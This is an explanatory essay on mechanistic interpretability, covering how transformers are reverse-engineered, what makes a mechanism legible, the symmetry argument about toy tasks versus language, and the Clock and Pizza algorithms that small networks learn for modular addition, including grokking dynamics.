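# Algorithmic toy tasks and natural language as sources of legible neural network mechanisms

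## What a legible mechanism is, and the argument from symmetry

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training rather than from a programmer, so even the people who built a network cannot simply read its method off the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering the method to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

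The field's most complete results concern small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one network adds two numbers and finds the remainder after division by 113. The network turns the numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. Other teams have described in detail small networks that combine the rotations and reflections of a polygon, or that pick the largest number from a list. Researchers have only partial descriptions of networks trained on ordinary text.

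One explanation of the difference is that the artificial tasks have exact symmetries, which push a network towards simple internal features that a person can recognise. On this view, language lacks such symmetries, so we can infer little about frontier models, the most capable current language models, from the success with toy networks. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "legible" and "symmetry" mean, and people use both words loosely.

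### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be whole numbers in a toy task. Its embedding is a table that assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the sequence. Every later component computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything added so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further, stating that components in different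 layers and positions have no other channel between them.

Attention heads and MLP neurons do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of the information from each, scaled by its weight. Separate parts of the head determine the weights and the transformation, and researchers can study them separately. An MLP neuron works within a single position. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an older and simpler type of network that is now one part of each transformer layer.) *Failure by Interference* (2025) treats such a neuron as a fixed vector multiplied by an activation strength. Only the strength depends on the input, so the neuron's contribution varies in size but always lies along the same line.

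After the last layer, the unembedding converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with only the embedding and unembedding, and no heads or neurons, can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack", because its output depends only on the current token. Anything beyond these statistics has to come from the heads and neurons.

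### Causal interventions

A neuron that is active whenever the answer is "Paris" may be producing the answer, or its activity may only correlate with it. Researchers test this by changing the neuron's activation and observing the output. The crudest method is ablation, which sets the activation to zero or to its average. Patching is less crude because it replaces the activation with the one from a different input.

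*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one stored from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the output doesn't change, the information is somewhere else.

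Activation patching gives more control than ablation over which information is disturbed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about the Colosseum, which carries many facts, including that the sentence is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and states a location. Ablation can disturb all of these at once, while a patch from "The Louvre is in" disturbs only the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model keeps track of the language.

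The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activity from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activity into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose that a neuron fires only if heads A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, while corrupting A alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who only corrupts heads one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some language models contain backup heads that do little until the usual head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. They also stress that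 a patching result holds for the prompts tested and may not hold for others.

### What counts as legible

Here, a legible mechanism is a description of how a network computes its output that a person can follow. The description must pass four tests: it is much shorter than the weights, it matches them, it predicts what the network does on new inputs, and it still holds under causal interventions on the network.

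Shortness matters because the full list of weights is already a perfectly accurate description, but a useless one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count description length among several measures of an explanation's simplicity. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured shortness by the computation a proof requires. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then looked for short proofs that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that exploits the way the network divides into separate paths needs only about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees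 95.3 percent. Proofs that rely more on the interpretation (the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to) need only about $2^{21}$, but their best guarantee falls to around 70 percent. A short description that is only roughly right gives a weaker guarantee because whatever it leaves out looks like noise, and the guarantee must hold even if that noise has the worst possible effect.

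A description can also produce the right answers by steps the model doesn't use. Someone adding nine hours and five hours on a clock will probably get fourteen and subtract twelve, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues uses rotation. A list of inputs and outputs would not distinguish the two methods. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a companion paper also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, uses the term "explanatory faithfulness" for the requirement that one should be able to locate the stages of the explanation in the layers of the model.

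*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A good description should let us predict the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish how well an explanation fits the data its inventor had from how well it fits data that came later, and compare the two kinds of data to a training set and a test set.

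Researchers in this field trust intervention tests most, but a network can pass one without having learned the proposed algorithm. They usually write down a candidate algorithm with intermediate variables, choose a map that locates those variables in the network's activations, change a variable in the algorithm and its counterpart in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also tests this on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a flexible enough map, an algorithm for this task agreed 100 percent with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. An intervention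 is therefore strong evidence only if the map is simple, for instance linear. The map is part of the description, so the test of shortness applies to it too.

Legibility also comes in grades. The lowest is a readable feature, meaning a neuron or a direction in the residual stream that responds to something a person can name. Such features are easy to mislabel. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study of the language model BERT in which annotators assigned very different meanings to the same directions, depending on which collection of text supplied the example sentences. Even a correct label doesn't explain how the network computes the feature or establish whether anything later in the network uses it.

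A partial circuit is a set of components with known roles that together account for one behaviour on one family of prompts. The best-known example is the circuit for the John-and-Mary sentences above in the small language model GPT-2. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, and the account does not cover the MLP neurons.

The highest grade is a complete algorithm, which covers every step from embedding to logits for every input the task allows. Nanda and colleagues claim to have found one for modular addition. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* favours pursuing full understanding but acknowledges how far off this is for language models. It grants that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, and adds that the strictest available measures give every existing technique a score of exactly zero.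 A claim that legibility will or won't carry over to language models can therefore be true of one grade and false of another.

### Groups, symmetries and frequencies

On a clock face with the hours numbered 0 to 11, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so $9+5=2$. This arithmetic is called addition modulo 12, and the hours form a group under it. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set, where the bracketing of a longer sum doesn't affect the result, one member changes nothing (here 0), and every member has an inverse that undoes it (7 undoes 5).

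The six moves that leave an equilateral triangle looking the same form another group. Three are rotations (one of them by zero degrees) and three are reflections. Combining two moves means doing one after the other, and unlike with the hours, the order matters. A nonzero rotation followed by a reflection leaves the corners in a different arrangement from the same reflection followed by the same rotation.

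An exact task symmetry is a transformation of the inputs that changes the correct output in a fixed, known way for every input. If the task is to add two hours, moving the first hour on by one moves the answer on by one. If the task is to combine two moves of the triangle, an extra rotation in front of the first move puts the same extra rotation in front of the answer. Ordinary text has no exact symmetry like this. If "March" is replaced with "April" throughout a newspaper, some sentences still make sense, others become false, and those about a protest march become nonsense. At most, text might have a statistical symmetry, an approximate regularity such as two months appearing together at a rate that depends mainly on the interval between them.

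The connection between symmetry and simple features runs through the Fourier transform. Consider any quantity that has a value at each hour of the clock, say the activation of one neuron. However jagged it is, one can build it by adding together waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the dial: a constant, a cosine and a sine for each of one to five cycles, and a single alternating wave for six. That makes twelve waves for twelve hours. The Fourier transform computes how much of each frequency the quantity contains. If $x_g$ is the value at hour $g$, the amount at frequency $k$ is

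$$\hat{x}_k=\sum_{g=0}^{11} x_g\,e^{-2\pi i k g/12},$$

where the complex exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine together.

Waves matter here because of what happens to them when the clock moves on. By the school formula for the cosine of a sum,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(g+1)}{12}=\cos\frac{2\pi k g}{12}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}-\sin\frac{2\pi k g}{12}\sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}.$$

The shifted wave is a mixture of only the old cosine and the old sine at the same frequency. These are the two coordinates of a point on a circle, which turns by $30k$ degrees each hour, so a single frequency needs at most two numbers. By contrast, one shift turns a feature that responds only to three o'clock into a feature for a neighbouring hour, so covering all its shifts takes twelve features. A Fourier feature in a network is a direction, or pair of directions, along which the activations vary as a sine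 or cosine of the quantity that the network represents.

The same idea works for other groups, with matrices in place of waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that cannot be broken into smaller ones. For the clock, each irrep is a single frequency. For the triangle, *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) shows how the obvious representation, in which each move shuffles a list of six entries, breaks into three types of irrep. The first assigns 1 to every move. The second assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections, so it records only whether the triangle has been turned over. The third assigns each move the 2×2 matrix that moves the triangle in the plane. The corresponding Fourier transform has one coefficient for each of the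 first two irreps and four for the third, giving six coefficients, the same as the number of moves.

### A finite table and an open-ended text

These tasks differ from language in other ways besides symmetry. Addition modulo 113 has $113\times113=12{,}769$ possible inputs, and the right answer is known for each. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30 percent of the inputs and could check it on all the rest. This task ground truth is a large part of the appeal. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) gives the usual reason for studying algorithmic tasks, which is that one can check a proposed circuit against an algorithm already known to solve the problem.

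We can know a task's correct answers without knowing how a given network gets them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a case in which two teams studied the same group task, where the correct answers were not in doubt, and arrived at contradictory mechanisms that each looked valid.

Text has no complete table of inputs and correct outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of only ten tokens, and most of them have no single correct continuation. For example, "The Colosseum is in" could be followed by "Rome", "Italy" or "danger". The text also doesn't label the variables behind it, such as the topic, the speaker's intention, or which of two people a pronoun refers to. The model has to infer them, and so does the researcher, who must guess which variables matter before designing prompts that vary one and hold the others fixed. This weakens the tests of legibility, because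 researchers can check predictions only on a sample of inputs and can intervene only on the prompts they thought of.

### The argument

The symmetry argument can now be set out in steps.

1. Some networks trained on toy tasks are fully legible.
2. They are legible because their tasks have exact symmetries.
3. Natural language has no such symmetries.
4. So this kind of legibility will not be found in frontier language models.

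The argument has a gap before its last step. A stove may explain why one house is warm, but a house without a stove can still be warm because it has radiators. The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that this kind of legibility *requires* an exact symmetry. That is much stronger than the claim that symmetry produced legibility in the cases examined so far, and evidence for the weaker claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the stronger one.

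Whether premise 1 holds depends on the four tests. The relevant evidence is how much of a toy network's behaviour the published description explains, whether the description still holds after the network is retrained from a different random initialization, and how disputes between rival descriptions of the same network turn out.

The trouble with premise 2 is that toy tasks are small, noise-free and single-purpose as well as symmetric, and any of these properties might be the real cause of legible mechanisms. Theory could help by deriving the features from the symmetry and the training process. Comparisons that remove the symmetry and keep the other properties could also help. The maximum-finding networks of Gross and colleagues are one such comparison. Their task has a kind of symmetry, since shuffling the four numbers leaves the largest unchanged, but it has no equivalent of moving the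 clock on by an hour, because the only reversible relabelling of the numbers that preserves which is largest is the one that changes nothing. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies an intermediate case, multiplication modulo a number that is not prime. Modulo 12, both $4\times1$ and $4\times4$ equal 4, so multiplication by 4 cannot be undone and the numbers do not form a group, though plenty of structure remains. An opaque network trained on a perfectly symmetric task would also be informative, because it would show that symmetry is not enough to make a mechanism legible.

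Premise 3 depends largely on what "such" means. Few would dispute that English has no exact symmetry like the clock's. But Marchetti and colleagues open their paper by remarking that natural data is full of symmetry, and they note that reordering words sometimes preserves meaning and sometimes does not. The relevant evidence comes from measuring how closely the statistics of text follow a symmetry for months, numbers or places, and testing whether an approximate symmetry leads a network to the same features as an exact one.

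One can also test the conclusion directly by looking inside language models. Marchetti and colleagues cite several reports of Fourier features in large pretrained models that do arithmetic. Those reports mainly show that the features can be read from the models, and establishing that the models compute with them requires interventions.

The conclusion might also be true for reasons unrelated to symmetry. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, a paragraph-length explanation is unlikely to capture what they do; if one could, a far smaller model would presumably have been enough. Sharkey and colleagues worry that work on small toy models may reward methods that fail in the realistic settings that matter for safety. In that case, large models might contain legible mechanisms that the tools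 miss. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems with more immediate use. The team's reasons concern where its effort does the most good, which leaves open whether frontier models contain legible mechanisms.

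## Modular addition: an algorithm read out of the weights

Small transformers trained on arithmetic tables first attracted attention because they could master their training examples long before they could answer new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of a table, such as division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn what 5 or 12 meant only from the equations that contained it. One network, trained on half of the table, got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. They named this delayed jump grokking.

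In the same experiments, networks generally needed more of the table to learn less symmetrical operations. Those trained on $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97 memorised their training examples but never generalised, even with 95 percent of the table. But networks did learn a hybrid that divides when $y$ is odd and subtracts when $y$ is even, which is not a group operation. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, and the numbers formed a ring. How the network used the ring remained unclear until Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a similar network.

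### The network

The task was addition modulo 113, and the network was a one-layer transformer. It receives three tokens (the numbers $a$ and $b$, then an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each token has an embedding of 128 numbers. Four attention heads bring information from $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign, where 512 MLP neurons process it using the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

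Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set of about 3,800 pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so large weights persist only if they reduce the error. The network soon fitted its training pairs but took around 10,000 epochs to get nearly all the other pairs right.

Two facts make this network easier to analyse. Less than half a percent of the attention from the equals sign goes to itself, so each head effectively divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. The path that bypasses the MLP also matters little, since removing it leaves the accuracy unchanged. The logits are therefore close to the neurons' activations multiplied by one fixed matrix. This matrix, here called the output matrix, combines the MLP's output weights with the unembedding.

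### The Clock algorithm

The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_ka$ at each frequency $k$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. With $k=1$, the numbers 0 to 112 go once round a circle in order. With $k=14$, they go round fourteen times, so consecutive numbers are about an eighth of a turn apart. The embedding holds the sine and cosine of these angles. The later parts of the network use only five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called its key frequencies.

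Adding the numbers now means adding the angles, and the school formulas give the result:

$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb.$$

The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

The hard part is the products. No weighted sum of $\cos w_ka$ and $\cos w_kb$ equals their product, so the embedding and a fixed matrix would not be enough. An attention head can multiply, however, because its attention weights and the information they scale can both depend on the input. In this network, the share of attention that each head gives to $a$ is close to

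$$\tfrac12+\alpha(\cos w_ka-\cos w_kb)+\beta(\sin w_ka-\sin w_kb)$$

at a single frequency, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that differ between heads. This formula accounts for 98 to 99 percent of the variation. Two of the heads copy mainly sines and cosines of the same frequency as their attention weights, and so form products at frequencies 35 and 52. In the other two heads the variation in attention almost exactly cancels, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that this pair just amplifies the embedding. The products at the other three frequencies must then come from the MLP neurons.

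Finally, the network compares the sum with each candidate answer $c$. If $s$ is the angle of the sum, $w_k(a+b)$, and $t$ is the candidate's own angle, $w_kc$, the comparison is

$$\cos(s-t)=\cos t\,\cos s+\sin t\,\sin s.$$

This step needs no further multiplication of variables. For a given candidate, $\cos t$ and $\sin t$ are constants, and the output matrix can store them as weights. Adding up the key frequencies gives

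$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k A_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},$$

where the $A_k$ are positive constants. Every cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues call this method Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the Clock algorithm.

### Five plus four, modulo seven

The steps are easy to check by hand with a modulus of 7. Take $a=5$ and $b=4$, whose sum is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. So 5 becomes 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first angle formula gives

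$$(-0.223)(-0.901)-(-0.975)(-0.434)\approx-0.22,$$

and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two sevenths of a turn, so the sum is 2. The candidates then score as follows, with all the $A_k$ set to 1:

| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
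| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone picks the right answer, but its margin over the runners-up, 1 and 3, is only about 0.38. Frequency 2 moves those two further round the circle from the right answer, which raises the margin to about 1.60. It also moves 5 and 6 closer, but they were too far behind for this to matter. Adding frequency 3, the only one left, would bring every wrong candidate's total score to exactly −0.5 and raise the margin to 3.5.

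Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. The numbers occupy 113 evenly spaced points on the circle, and since 113 is prime, changing the frequency only changes which number occupies which point. Some wrong answer is therefore always next to the right one and scores only 0.0015 lower. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because $14\times8=112$ is almost a whole number of turns. Nanda and colleagues point out that the same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so using both frequencies eliminates it. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961), so a third frequency, such as 52, is needed to lower its score. With equal weights on all five key frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answers score about 2.6.

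The size of the margin matters because training pushes the network to assign a high probability to the right answer, not just to rank it first. With a margin of 0.0015, the network would have to multiply its logits by several thousand to do this, and weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

### Testing the account

The first clue to the algorithm was periodicity. Only six frequencies appear in the embedding in appreciable amounts, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The Fourier transform of the logits over both $a$ and $b$ has 12,769 components, of which only 20 are large. These 20 are the products of sines and cosines that the angle formulas require.

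The output matrix allows a sharper test. If the algorithm is right, this matrix should have a rank of about 10, with a sine and a cosine pattern for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from ten such patterns with an error less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. Each pattern is paired with a direction in the space of neuron activations, along which the network should compute $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$. A single term of this form explains between 93 and 98 percent of the variation along each direction. The whole formula for the logits, with only five fitted constants, explains 95 percent of the variation in 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

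For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of one key frequency and their products explain more than 85 percent of the neuron's variation. Each of these neurons also affects the logits almost entirely at its own frequency, so the network roughly performs five calculations in parallel and adds up the results.

All of this could be true of a network that gets its answers another way. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1.

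| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---:|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos w_k(a+b)$ and $\sin w_k(a+b)$ parts of the neurons' activations | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | $5.27$ |
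| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |

Guessing at random gives a loss of 4.7, so the network without its ten directions is worse than random. The other changes do almost no harm, and most of them improve the loss, which suggests that the parts outside the formula are mainly noise. One change reduces the loss by 77 percent, but the network was already making practically no errors, so the contrast between keeping and deleting the ten directions is much more convincing evidence. That contrast also doesn't depend on a flexible map between the algorithm and the network, since a Fourier transform is linear and its form is fixed in advance.

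### Retraining and other architectures

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points, and each ended up with its own set of three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In every case, deleting the key frequencies made the network perform worse than random, while deleting all the others improved it. The algorithm therefore carries over from one training run to the next, but the key frequencies have to be read off each network separately.

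The researchers also varied the amount of training data, used two layers instead of one, and changed the modulus to 53 and 109. All the networks that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. But one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs had just two key frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 64 percent of the variation in its logits. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had embeddings that were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

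Other architectures learn similar features. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and has no attention heads, on the same task. The network used six frequencies, and its unembedding had an effective rank of 12, again two per frequency. Deleting any single frequency left accuracy above 99 percent. Deleting three reduced it to 87 percent, four to 28 percent, and all six to chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds periodic features that combine through trigonometric identities, in an image generator with the numbers represented as pictures.

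Simpler weights do not seem to produce a simpler algorithm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) restricted most of a transformer's weights to −1 and +1, hoping it would learn a discrete method that is easier to read. The network learned much the same Fourier features, with more noise. Li adds that finding such features doesn't establish exactly which algorithm a network uses, because several algorithms can be built on them.

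### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They devised two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden improvement and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits contain only the key frequencies, so it falls as the Clock algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies from the logits. Removing them breaks the Clock algorithm but does fairly little damage to a memorised table, which is spread over all the frequencies.

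Together the two measures divide training into three phases. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorises. Its training loss and excluded loss fall together, so it is fitting the data without the key frequencies. The second phase, circuit formation, lasts until about epoch 9,400. Excluded loss rises, so the network is relying increasingly on the key frequencies, even for pairs it has memorised. Restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary test loss stays flat. The third phase, cleanup, lasts until epoch 14,000. Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised table, and the test loss suddenly drops.

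Grokking in this network therefore looks sudden only when judged by accuracy on unseen pairs. The network contains a working algorithm well before that accuracy jumps, but leftover memorisation masks the algorithm's output. During circuit formation, deleting the frequencies the algorithm does not use immediately raises accuracy on unseen pairs.

The measures have limits. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. A measure that merely changes before grokking is not impressive either. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), all 179 networks that grokked had memorised their training data first, so, as the paper points out, anything that changes during memorisation will precede grokking. Restricted and excluded loss are more convincing because they come from deleting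 parts of a known mechanism.

Cleanup can also continue long after test accuracy has risen. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In simple MLP networks, the effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value, and it took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. A network examined right after grokking may therefore be messier than it will eventually become. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by training for 40,000 epochs.

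Their explanation of why the jump is delayed has held up less well than the algorithm. They found that the network never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, and they gave weight decay the central role. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues developed the similar idea that the general solution produces larger logits than the memorised one for the same total size of weights, but takes longer to learn. From this they predicted that a network could also go backwards, from perfect to poor test accuracy, and then observed it.

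But Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, obtained grokking modulo 113 with no weight decay. Once a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to scale up all the logits, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the correct logit is so large that the computer rounds the others away, and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that grows more slowly, and an MLP then grokked while its weights grew substantially. When they instead removed the scaling from each training update, the network generalised without the long delay. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use weight decay and also find three stages, but their network's weights keep growing through the first of two generalisation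 stages. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews the rival explanations and concludes that nobody has yet unified them.

Grokking and legibility are separate, which matters for the symmetry argument. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs generalised immediately and learned the same algorithm as the networks that grokked.

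### How legible the network is

The Clock algorithm does best when tested against the weights and against interventions. Its sines and cosines can be located in the embedding, the attention heads, the neurons and the output matrix, and deleting them destroys the network's ability to add. The gaps are modest. The algorithm fits 79 neurons less well and leaves 5 percent of the variation in the logits unexplained.

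Prediction is harder to judge. The formula gives the right answer for pairs outside the training set, but so does any correct method of addition, and the network makes almost no mistakes for the formula to predict. Changing the network is more revealing. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23, then replaced its ReLU function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but fell to about 4 percent, which is chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. The Fourier account explains this pattern. ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and because the neurons' waves are evenly staggered around the circle, the contributions from $x$ cancel and only those from $|x|$ remain.

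The weakest result is on shortness. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that the original analysis describes the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute one from the other. One could check that step only by running the neurons on every possible input, which is no shorter than the network itself. They explained the step for a slightly different transformer, whose heads always divide their attention equally and which uses a variant called the Pizza algorithm. Each of its neurons has a preferred angle and writes to the logits at twice that angle. Because the preferred angles are spread roughly evenly, adding up the neurons' outputs estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and that area is a multiple of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

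In practice, this estimate has errors of only 3 to 5 percent. Using the weights alone, without trying every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only a loose upper bound on the error of 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. Of the 151 such networks they trained, 100 had the required match between input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had it in all but a few neurons.

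Premise 1 of the symmetry argument, that some toy networks are fully legible, is nearly true of this one. The description covers every step and every input, and is incomplete only inside the MLP. But the network does only one task, and Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to this task. It also helped that they knew the numbers form a cycle, which suggests trying a Fourier transform. Most of the structure is immediately visible in the Fourier basis.

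## Knowing the answer and knowing the algorithm: networks trained on group operations

A network that represents numbers as points on circles can add them in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found an alternative to the Clock algorithm by fixing a transformer's attention so that every head always gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight. Such a head can't multiply, because the Clock's multiplication relies on attention weights that vary with the input. The network still learned to add perfectly modulo 59, and its embeddings still formed circles.

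### The Pizza algorithm

With equal attention, the neurons receive the average of two points on a circle, which is their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can add by working out which line the midpoint is on. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name Pizza.

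The direction of the midpoint is half the angle of the sum, possibly with an extra half turn. Doubling it gives the angle of the sum and removes the ambiguity. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value between them. Pizza therefore needs absolute values where the Clock needs products. At one frequency, the logits for a candidate $c$ are

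$$\text{Clock: }\cos w_k(a+b-c),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and 0.5 for 0 and 4. It is zero for 5 and 11, which also add up to 4, because they are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they add up to 10, so this circle alone cannot distinguish the two sums. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is close to the centre, which still makes its sum hard to distinguish from others.

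Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embedding. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 33 percent, and it failed completely at particular values of $a-b$. Keeping three circles raised its accuracy to 91 percent. In a standard transformer with one circle, accuracy did not depend on $a-b$, and three circles gave 100 percent accuracy. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's single-circle logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

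A further test compared a logit's response to small changes in the embedding of $a$ with its response to small changes in the embedding of $b$. The two responses should be the same under the Pizza algorithm, which only adds the embeddings, whereas they should generally differ under the Clock algorithm, which multiplies them. Their similarity was 99 percent in the fixed-attention network and 33 percent in the standard one.

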